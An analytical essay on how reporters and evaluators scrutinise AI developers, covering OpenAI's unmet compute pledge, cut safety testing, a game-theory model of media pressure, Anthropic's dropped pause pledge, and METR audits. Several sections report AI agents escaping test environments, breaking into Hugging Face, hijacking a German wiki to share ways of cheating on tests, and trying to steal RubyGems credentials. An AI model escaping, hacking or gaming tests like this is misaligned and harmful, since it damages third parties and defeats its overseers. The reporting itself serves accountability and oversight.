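In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", compute being the processing power of its chips. OpenAI disbanded the team the following May. Within days, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that share. About six people familiar with its work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. The company didn't respond to his questions.

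OpenAI's promise included a figure that could go in a headline, but its terms were too vague to enforce. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team with 1% after ten months was still on schedule. OpenAI could also have argued that safety research elsewhere in the company counted towards "the effort", though it would then have had to publish some numbers.

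Six anonymous sources are much stronger evidence than one if each has firsthand knowledge. Suppose an unhappy employee would report a broken promise 90% of the time if the company had broken it and 30% of the time if it hadn't. One such source would raise a reader's belief that the company broke the promise from 50% to 75%. Six who had each seen the budgets firsthand would raise it to 99.9%, but six repeating one colleague's account would leave it at 75%. Kahn's sources didn't agree on everything, which is some evidence that they weren't all repeating one account. Most said the shortage had worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, but one said it had been there from the start. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, had also complained under his own name of "struggling for compute".

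Two years later, according to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation reported that the team had received only around 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware. The two accounts may share sources, but the second makes the first more believable.

### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but now had days, sometimes less than a week, which a current tester called "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model being tested as o3, which OpenAI released five days after the Financial Times story.

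This is the weakest of the six cases, although it had the most sources. The reporting compared OpenAI's testing with its own past practice, and a change in practice is less damning than a broken promise. A week of automated tests could also, in principle, cover more than months of testing by hand. The sources did say that testing had become less thorough, which matters more than the number of days, but readers can't check that claim and will remember "days, not months" instead.

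### Before the Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it didn't say how long it had taken to notice. Reuters pieced together a timeline that month from accounts by unnamed insiders and Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder. According to the report, which The Straits Times ran as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the agent tried to leave its test environment around 9 July and was inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI realized its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the two companies first spoke about it around 20 July.

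OpenAI said that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but wouldn't name any. In September it gave a more flattering account in a statement that Engadget printed in full in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI said it had begun working with Hugging Face immediately and had "disclosed publicly the very next day". That is consistent with Reuters' timeline if the count starts from 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. Someone who read only that sentence from OpenAI would think it had caught the problem within a day.

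OpenAI's own technical report in August was more damaging than the Reuters story. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were using a software flaw to reach the open internet. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The New York Times then reported on emails its reporters had seen, in which two OpenAI employees warned top executives, months before the break-in, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, dates the story to 29 September. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra precautions followed. In the reply the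 Times printed, OpenAI's spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously, and he didn't dispute the emails.

These warnings deserve more weight than most ignored warnings because they were about monitoring, which is what failed. Any company with thousands of employees will have some ignored warnings in its email, and reporters search for them after a disaster. The story's effect is less clear. The day before it was published, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had security concerns. The article can't have caused that decision, though the newspaper's questions beforehand might have contributed.

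### Fifteen thousand edits to a German wiki

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs a small AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and other researchers searched the internet for signs of AI agents acting without permission. They found more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a mostly dormant German site for programmers, where agents had been swapping ways to cheat on tests since May. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26", according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters story republished by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

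The wiki edits were good evidence that OpenAI's agents had been there, but they didn't show what the company knew, so Reuters relied on insiders for that. Two said officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet, and four said attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. A day after publication, it acknowledged the incident but didn't explain why it had waited, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

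OpenAI said in its statement that it had considered the incident similar to ones it had already shared. The comparison has some basis, because OpenAI had published earlier examples of agents using the internet in ways it hadn't intended, but this time the agents had taken over somebody else's website.

A week later Nightingale linked OpenAI to a second incident. RubyGems, a service through which programmers share code, had closed registration for four days in May after a flood of new accounts and junk files. Security companies named the attack GemStuffer and studied it for four months. One analyst suspected an AI, but nobody suspected an AI laboratory, according to Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026). Nightingale noticed "OAI" in the file names. The Wall Street Journal reported on the finding, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

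In *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey report that OpenAI said its agents had used the site for "benign tasks", but researchers said the agents had also tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw. Infobae points out that OpenAI described what the agents were meant to do, while the people running the site had to deal with what they actually did. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

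### What reporters managed to check

Nearly all of this reporting concerns a developer's internal conduct. The exceptions are the computing pledge, which was a promise, and the part of the Hugging Face story about a safeguard that failed. None of the six investigations tested a claim about what a model can do or an estimate of future risk. Reporters' main advantage over other outsiders is that employees will talk to them, and employees know about skipped tests and refused budgets.

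Written evidence made the biggest difference to how OpenAI responded. The company conceded the main facts within a day when reporters had contracts or when the agents' traces were on the public internet. It didn't answer when Kahn had only people's word for the missing chips, and it alleged inaccuracies without naming them when Reuters relied largely on insiders for its July timeline. As a rough guide, a story that quotes a document or compares a dated promise with what happened later deserves more trust than one with several anonymous sources, and much more than one with a single source.

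We know only about the investigations that succeeded, so nobody can say how many incidents remain undisclosed, at OpenAI or elsewhere. Nightingale found two incidents that OpenAI had not made public, and OpenAI then disclosed six more. Outsiders had therefore found two of at least eight, though some of the six may have been too minor or too recent for anyone to have reported.

### What stands in the way

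AI companies have few duties to tell the public what went wrong. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. In Europe, the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators, who can therefore know about an incident that reporters and the public don't. But the deadlines in the EU code that OpenAI signed don't cover this kind of event, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when.

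Insiders who tell reporters what a developer has not disclosed take a personal risk. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI after losing trust in its leaders, could say so openly because he had refused to sign the exit agreement. Whistleblower laws may reduce the risk, but mostly for people who report to the authorities.

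Insiders can also complain internally without effect. In 2024 the Times revealed that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum more than a year earlier. The company had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because the forum held no customer data. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner criticized the company's security and was later fired for leaking. He called the dismissal political, and OpenAI said it was unrelated to his criticism.

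The threats in these cases were aimed at sources, but companies can influence reporters more gently by offering interviews or early access to a new model under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. A reporter who relies on this access has a reason not to annoy the company. Embargoes can help accuracy by giving everyone time to read, but the 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview would take about eight hours to read at two minutes a page.

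Reuters and the researchers refused to show OpenAI the wiki report before publication. OpenAI complained that it couldn't respond meaningfully to findings it hadn't seen. The complaint was reasonable, because a company that sees findings early can sometimes correct a real mistake, but it can also publish its own version first. A reporter can reduce the risks of publishing a mistake and of being scooped by sending the company a list of specific factual claims a day or two ahead and withholding the full document.

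Few reporters are equipped to uncover what AI developers don't disclose. Shakeel Hashim of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, estimated in early 2025 that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and about 100 part-time. Twenty people could hardly read every system card, let alone cultivate sources inside a dozen companies. The number of reporters has presumably grown since then, but the amount of work has grown too.

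### Finding a story and spreading it

Most of the people who found these six stories were specialists, but few worked at specialist outlets. Kahn, for example, is the AI editor of a business magazine. The people who found the wiki edits didn't work in journalism, and they gave their report exclusively to a news agency whose customers could reprint it.

Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) ran on a Canadian news site the same morning. Within two hours, the Danish tabloid B.T. had published a short, free version, *Sværm af AI-agenter kaprede tysk hjemmeside i hidtil ukendt hændelse* (2026). It kept the most important allegation, that OpenAI had known for weeks and stayed silent, but left out the cheating and OpenAI's response to the wiki story. It also described the agents' bulletin board as a reference work, probably because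 the two Danish words look alike. In India, NDTV's headline, *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, merged the wiki incident with the Hugging Face break-in and misspelled "rogue".

Nobody seems to have counted how often a specialist's finding reaches a wide audience. Counting would be hard because researchers are least likely to come across the findings that never spread. The RubyGems case suggests that a company's fame makes the difference. Security companies wrote about the attack for months without attracting much notice outside their trade, and it became international news once somebody could link it to a famous company. A careful finding about a lesser-known developer might never reach a wide audience.

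Paywalls matter less for people who read only a sentence or two. A Bahamian government trade website reproduced just the headline and summary of the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), with a link for subscribers, and those were enough to convey the accusation that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time. Free outlets retold the rest. A paywall mainly hides what a reader needs to judge the accusation, such as how the newspaper got its information and how the company replied.

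Length can have the same effect. The New Yorker investigation ran to 16,000 words (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*), which would take most people more than an hour to read. Nearly everyone who didn't read it in full will have learned of it through a summary.

### Who pays, and who wants the story told

The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and disclosed this in its article about the ignored emails. A newspaper would publish such emails whether or not it had a grudge, so the lawsuit gives little reason to doubt that they exist. But the lawsuit could affect choices that readers can't see, such as how many reporters the Times assigns to OpenAI and whether it would give similar emails from another company as much space.

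Licensing deals can tempt news outlets to go easy on the developers that pay them. OpenAI pays several publishers to use their articles, including the Financial Times and the owners of The Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker, which all signed deals in 2024. All three publications have since run damaging stories about OpenAI. Vox's parent company announced its own deal a week after Vox published OpenAI's exit documents. So a deal doesn't stop an outlet from investigating the company that pays it, but we can't tell whether it makes editors slower to start, because we can't see the stories that nobody pursued.

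Ownership is a more serious conflict of interest. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show. Zvi's reaction in *OpenAI #16* was "RIP". OpenAI could influence the show's coverage without censoring anything, because the presenters know who employs them. Viewers should treat the show's claims about OpenAI much like company announcements, and shouldn't count them as independent confirmation.

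Philanthropists also pay for some AI reporting. The Tarbell Center has offered journalists a $50,000 stipend, training, and a nine-month placement at outlets such as *Time*, *The Guardian* and Bloomberg. One objection is that people who fund AI journalism tend to think AI is dangerous, and their fellows may therefore look for danger. Defenders can reply that editors at the host outlet still decide what to print, that newsrooms couldn't otherwise afford the work, and that sceptics of AI risk can apply as well. Editorial control protects well against false stories but poorly against slant, because editors can't check articles that nobody proposed. Outlets could partly address this by naming the funder beside the reporter's byline.

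Sources also have interests. Infobae observes that a new group like Nightingale becomes important by finding what the laboratories leave out. Some of the memos behind the New Yorker investigation came from Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who had both left OpenAI to found competitors, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei knew OpenAI from the inside, but his own company gains when customers distrust Altman. His notes are better evidence of particular events, which other people can confirm, than of Altman's character.

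## Do developers act differently when the news is bad?

After Vox published OpenAI's exit agreements, the company gave up a clause it said it had never used. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives two more examples of companies backing down. Google adjusted its AI search answers in 2024 after one of them suggested putting glue in pizza sauce. Apple apologised in 2019 and began asking users' permission after *The Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. These changes were probably cheap, and the old practices were hard to defend. Making an AI model safe can be expensive, though, and a company that cares only about profit will do it only if bad news would cost it more.

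### When safety pays

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues asked whether news coverage could make selfish developers choose safety without legal pressure. They used evolutionary game theory, in which people and companies copy whatever has worked well for others.

Each round of the game pairs one user with one developer. The developer has made its product either safe, which costs it c, or unsafe, which costs it nothing. It gains b if the user adopts the product. The user gains if she adopts a safe product and loses a larger amount if she adopts an unsafe one. She can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow the advice of one of two kinds of media. Accurate media investigate developers, judge them correctly with probability q, and charge for the service. Careless media are free, but their advice is no better than a coin toss.

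| What the user does | Chance that she adopts a safe product | Chance that she adopts an unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts everything | 100% | 100% |
| Adopts nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Follows careless media | 50% | 50% |
| Follows accurate media | q | 1 − q |

Safe and unsafe developers do equally well with every user except those who follow accurate media. If these users make up a share m of the total, a safe developer earns m × (q − (1 − q)) × b more from them than an unsafe one. Safety therefore pays only if

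m(2q − 1)b > c

With the researchers' usual values, q is 0.9, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1, so more than 31% of users must follow accurate media (0.1 ÷ 0.32). If the media are right only 60% of the time, no share is enough, because even if everybody followed them, a safe developer would gain just 0.08, less than the 0.1 cost of safety. The required share also rises with the cost of safety, reaching 63% at 90% accuracy if c doubles to 0.2.

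In this model, the blanket distrust that pollsters find would not give developers a reason to make their products safer, because users who reject every AI product would reject a safe one too.

### Why vigilance doesn't last

Whether users will pay for accurate news depends on how many developers are safe. In one set of runs, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and pays 0.05 for news that is right 90% of the time. If a share s of developers are safe, her expected payoff is 0.44s − 0.13 from following the news, 1.2s − 0.8 from adopting everything, and zero from abstaining. The news is therefore worth its price only if between 30% and 88% of developers are safe.

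Above 88%, she does better to trust everyone and save the money. So users stop following the news once it has worked, unsafe developers return to exploit them, and accurate news becomes worth paying for again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found this cycle both in their equations and in simulations of individual users and developers.

Below 30%, she is better off avoiding AI altogether. Accurate news then has no audience, and developers have no reason to improve. Of the 1,172,286 starting mixes of users and developers tested, 38.6% collapsed into a state where every product is unsafe and nobody uses any. A small difference at the start can decide the outcome. In one pair of runs, an industry that began with 50% safe developers kept cycling, while one that began with 45% collapsed.

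The 38.6% isn't a forecast, because the researchers spaced the starting mixes evenly and nobody knows which of them resembles the AI industry. Collapse also needn't be permanent. In simulations where people occasionally switch strategies at random, cooperation recovered even when every developer began unsafe and every user abstained. For now, complacency looks like a more realistic worry than collapse. Regardless of what people tell pollsters about the companies, ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026).

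### What the model leaves out

In the model, an unsafe product harms only the person who uses it. That fits a chatbot that leaks private conversations or gives bad medical advice, but not one that helps a stranger build a weapon. If the unsafe product were as useful to its user as the safe one, she would gain 0.4 by adopting every product and always less by paying for news. Nobody would follow accurate media, m would be zero, and developers would never gain by making their products safe. Downs's problem therefore applies to most of the claims in frontier safety policies. Coverage could still give developers a reason to be safe if enough users cared about harm to other people.

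Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also left out biased media, though they suggest adding them later. Their accurate outlet is equally good at recognising safe and unsafe developers, but a slanted one may not be. A developer's incentive to be safe depends on how much more often the outlet recommends safe products than unsafe ones, so an outlet can catch nearly every unsafe developer and still give developers too little reason to be safe. For example, an outlet that warns readers about 95% of unsafe developers and 80% of safe ones recommends 5% of unsafe products and 20% of safe ones, a difference of 15 points. Even if everyone followed its recommendations, safety would bring in only 0.06, less than the 0.1 it costs.

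Each user in the model listens to at most one outlet, and the model leaves out employees, investors and regulators. The research also includes no data on real companies. Two stories that broke in the same week of 2026 offer a rough test of how real users behave.

### A pledge and a quarrel

On 24 February, Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

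Anthropic explained that its tests were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove the risk was high. Governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic argued that if one company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

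Anthropic gave up less than it might seem. GovAI's analysts pointed out that a footnote had already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without similar safeguards. Anthropic also kept the protections already in place. The analysts had thought a real pause unlikely anyway, and they came to see the new policy more favorably after a rather negative first reaction. The newsletter writer thezvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments.

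A pledge to pause is useful to reporters even if it has an escape clause, because readers can easily follow a story about a company breaking it. GovAI's analysts expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic instead publishes a report admitting that the risk is unacceptable and explaining why it is going ahead. By dropping the pledge, Anthropic removed one of the few things that could have triggered Zaller's burglar alarm.

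The dispute with the Pentagon escalated three days later. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes" or lose its contract (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Anthropic refused to remove its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and ordered federal agencies to phase out its products. Hegseth said he was labelling it a supply-chain risk, a term that usually applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

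### What users did

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month. One-star reviews rose 775%. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when the app reached the top of Apple's US chart.

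A 295% rise could still mean that few people deleted the app. Lee, of the analytics firm Sensor Tower, didn't say how many had, but if one user in a thousand deletes it on a normal day, about four in a thousand did that Saturday. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% from Friday to Saturday but were down only 2% from the previous week. Its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

All these figures are estimates, and the firms that make them disagree. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's US downloads fell 5% on the Sunday, while Similarweb, cited in Digiday's *In graphic detail*, estimates that they rose nearly 4%. The firms also disagree about which app had more downloads that day, but both found that Claude's downloads had jumped.

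We know much less about how users reacted to the policy change. If the dropped pledge drove users away, there were too few of them for anyone to notice. The two stories were only three days apart, so a few thousand people deleting Claude on the Wednesday would be hard to detect next to the much larger reaction at the weekend. No published estimate separates the two effects.

### Why the quarrel and not the pledge?

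Digiday argues that people responded to a visible fight rather than to fine print. That is partly right, but the dropped pledge wasn't hard to explain. Semafor covered the essentials in five sentences, including an executive's comment that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The bigger difference is probably that the quarrel had two prominent sides. In Zaller's theory, people take an interest when leading figures disagree, and in this quarrel the president attacked a company by name. Nobody of that rank seems to have attacked Anthropic for changing its safety policy.

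Users who objected to OpenAI's deal also had an obvious response. People posted guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude, and Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing another chatbot's memory. Claude users who disliked Anthropic's policy change had no obvious alternative, because few people could have said whether any other developer's promise was firmer. Anthropic's pledge also concerned a pause that might never have happened, whereas OpenAI had just signed a contract.

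Some of the anger had little to do with safeguards. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, people leaving ChatGPT also mentioned a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump. Others accused Altman of opportunism because he had backed Anthropic's stand before taking the contract. Uninstall data don't show whether someone left because they disliked Trump or because they were worried about autonomous weapons.

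The two companies' limits may not have differed much either. Fortune (2026) reported that the limits Altman described were "essentially the same" as Anthropic's. If so, people who switched over those limits gained little, and they moved to a company that had just weakened its own safety policy. Anthropic had given up a contract worth up to $200 million to keep its limits, but that was weak evidence about whether it would delay a profitable model it thought dangerous.

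### How much of the switching was due to the news?

Claude was already rising in the app rankings before the quarrel. It ranked 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January, according to Lee. Anthropic then ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and Claude moved up quickly. According to Huang, Anthropic spent nearly 13 times as much on advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. The March edition of *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from Apptopia, another analytics firm, credits Claude's success largely to a better product and to campaigns to get people to install the app.

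Apptopia's figures for daily US users partly support this. Claude's share of the leading chatbot apps grew from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February and 10% in March. Most of February had passed before the quarrel peaked, and the share multiplied by about 2.7 that month and by 2.5 in March, which looks more like a continuing trend than a sudden break. But growth that fast usually slows as an app gets bigger, and Apptopia's head of research called the March jump "a step function, not a trend line". The quarrel very likely helped, but nobody can say by how much.

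Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, by Huang's account, but uninstalls of ChatGPT stayed high for longer, peaking in the week of 9 to 15 March at about three times their usual level. Many of Claude's new users stayed for months. Apptopia put Claude's share at 13.1% in April and roughly 17% by its June edition. But the September edition of its *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Claude's daily users in August were 12% below their June peak, and its downloads 57% below their March high.

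This was a mild punishment for OpenAI. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 12% between the start of the year and the June brief, but they had already been falling for four months before the deal. In May, 66% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, up from 58% in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was "not stealing consumers" from it. But Apptopia later found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following month, which could be an early sign of lost subscriptions.

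### What the companies changed

OpenAI responded on the Monday after the deal, when Altman announced that the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes him as writing that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". The amendment suggests that critics of the original wording had a point. It came too soon for OpenAI to have waited to see how many customers it would eventually lose. Its own employees may have influenced the decision as much as its users did, but we can't determine that from the app data.

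Anthropic didn't restore its pledge after the February change. In July, version 3.4 of the policy still had a separate section for what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. Whether companies give way may depend on more than whether users leave. Amending a contract is much easier than promising to stop work while competitors continue, and bad publicity for Anthropic would not have stopped its competitors.

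News coverage can also bring punishment for keeping a safeguard. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. In August a federal court ruled that the supply-chain label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. To replace a $200 million contract, Anthropic would need about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. It may well have gained that many, but it couldn't have counted on them when it kept the safeguard. A developer with a less popular cause might not gain enough.

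### Publicity in other industries

Economists have measured the effect of publicity on companies more carefully outside AI. Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the US workplace-safety regulator, which in 2009 began issuing press releases about employers fined above a cut-off, usually $40,000. Employers fined just above and just below the cut-off had probably behaved about equally badly, so Johnson could compare later violations at workplaces near each group. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. The regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

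Johnson's result is the most encouraging sign that short news items can change conduct. But in his study an inspector had already visited the site, found a breach of a written rule and imposed a fine, so q was close to 1. A reporter writing about an AI developer's internal testing usually has no such finding to report. The neighbouring employers in his study also knew that an inspector could visit them next, and few AI developers fear anything comparable. One of Johnson's conditions does hold for AI. He found signs that employers improved to avoid trouble with their workers, and AI researchers have more bargaining power than most workers.

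*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, 2022) found that after a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The rise in violations is small, but the larger rise in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious. The true effect may be bigger, because regulators probably get some leads from newspapers and would miss those cases after a closure.

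Nobody could repeat that study for AI at present. Heese and his colleagues used counts from regulators, who recorded violations whether or not reporters were watching. No such count exists for AI developers, so if reporters stopped looking, the developers' public record might seem to improve.

Russia at the turn of the century had the opposite problem, with plenty of known abuses and weak courts. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Alexander Dyck, Natalya Volchkova and Luigi Zingales (2008) examined cases from 1999 to 2002 in which Russian companies had mistreated their shareholders. Coverage in British and American newspapers made a company more likely to reverse the mistreatment. Because newspapers might prefer cases that are about to be resolved anyway, the economists used the holdings of the Hermitage Fund, an investor that lobbied journalists to cover abuses. Hermitage had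 chosen its shares at the start of the period, so its holdings affected which cases got attention but didn't depend on how each case would end. Hermitage might also have put pressure on companies in other ways, which would make the press look more effective than it was.

The Russian case is the closest of the three to AI because publicity worked there without strong enforcement. But the victims were shareholders, and the foreign investors who read about them had money at stake because they could expect the same treatment if they bought shares. Hermitage also had a reason to pay for investigating the abuses. Investors in an AI developer have a similar interest in exposing unsafe conduct only when it threatens the company's value.

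Another weakness is that the public may blame every developer for an incident that one of them caused. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any developer's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation even if its own models had done no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, but this one is realistic because so many people can't tell the developers apart. Suppose an incident costs the industry $1 billion in lost business, split equally among five developers. The one that caused it loses $200 million, so a $300 million safeguard that would have prevented the incident wasn't worth buying for that developer, although it would have saved the industry a net $700 million.

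## Who can check safety claims before they reach the public?

Reporters who cover AI seldom have findings as solid as those of the inspectors in Matthew Johnson's workplace-safety study. Several kinds of people could provide such findings, but each sees only part of what happens inside a developer, and most cannot publish everything they see.

| Who checks | What they see | Who pays them | What they can publish |
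|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Donors | Its conclusions, minus what the developer redacts |
| US government testers | Models before release | Taxpayers | Officials told them in June 2026 to stop publishing |
| California's emergency services office | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Taxpayers | Anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |
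| The EU's AI Office | Safety reports on the most capable models | Taxpayers | Little, because it must protect trade secrets |
| Banks and lawyers preparing a share sale | Company records they ask for | The developer | The securities filing |
| Employees | Whatever their jobs show them | The developer | Little, unless they accept some personal risk |

### Where the idea came from

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that companies' ethical principles were of little use to outsiders who couldn't tell whether anyone followed them. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough for evidence to prove them wrong. "Our model is safe" is too vague, but "an outside team attacked our filter for three weeks and got through twice" would qualify. Their ten proposals included outside audits, red teaming (having people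 attack a system to find its weaknesses), bounties for reporting safety flaws, shared records of incidents, and logs that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did. Avin, Belfield and colleagues presented several of these ideas in *Science* in 2021.

Red teaming has probably advanced the most. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor each company's AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Anthropic also pays bounties to people who find ways around its safeguards. It has promised to log and search all its critical development work, but only as part of its plan for much more capable models. Incident sharing has gone worse. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' edits to the German wiki only after outsiders found them. Audits have begun, mostly on terms that evaluators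 negotiate with the developer.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

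According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, employees thought the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

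Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reports that METR could say whether it had relied on redacted material, and that it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the analysis of what might slow progress was missing. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months but said it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and readers can't examine the reasons for it. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

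Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would harm the company commercially and provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons are plausible, but only the second concerns safety, and an outsider can't tell which one explains a particular redaction.

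METR's finding was also less awkward for Anthropic than it may look, because the company was about to sell shares and investors may like to hear that its products are improving twice as fast as before. Letting METR publish that estimate is therefore weaker evidence of openness than letting it report a failed safeguard would be.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that the company didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reporter would have needed a leak to make that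 comparison. Readers still don't know how large the understatement was, partly because redactions limited the detail METR could give.

METR had already criticized Anthropic's reporting in May, when it wrote that the February Risk Report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion (METR, 2026). METR's objections included the company's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. A headline such as "Evaluator backs Anthropic" or "Evaluator faults Anthropic" would convey only half of METR's assessment.

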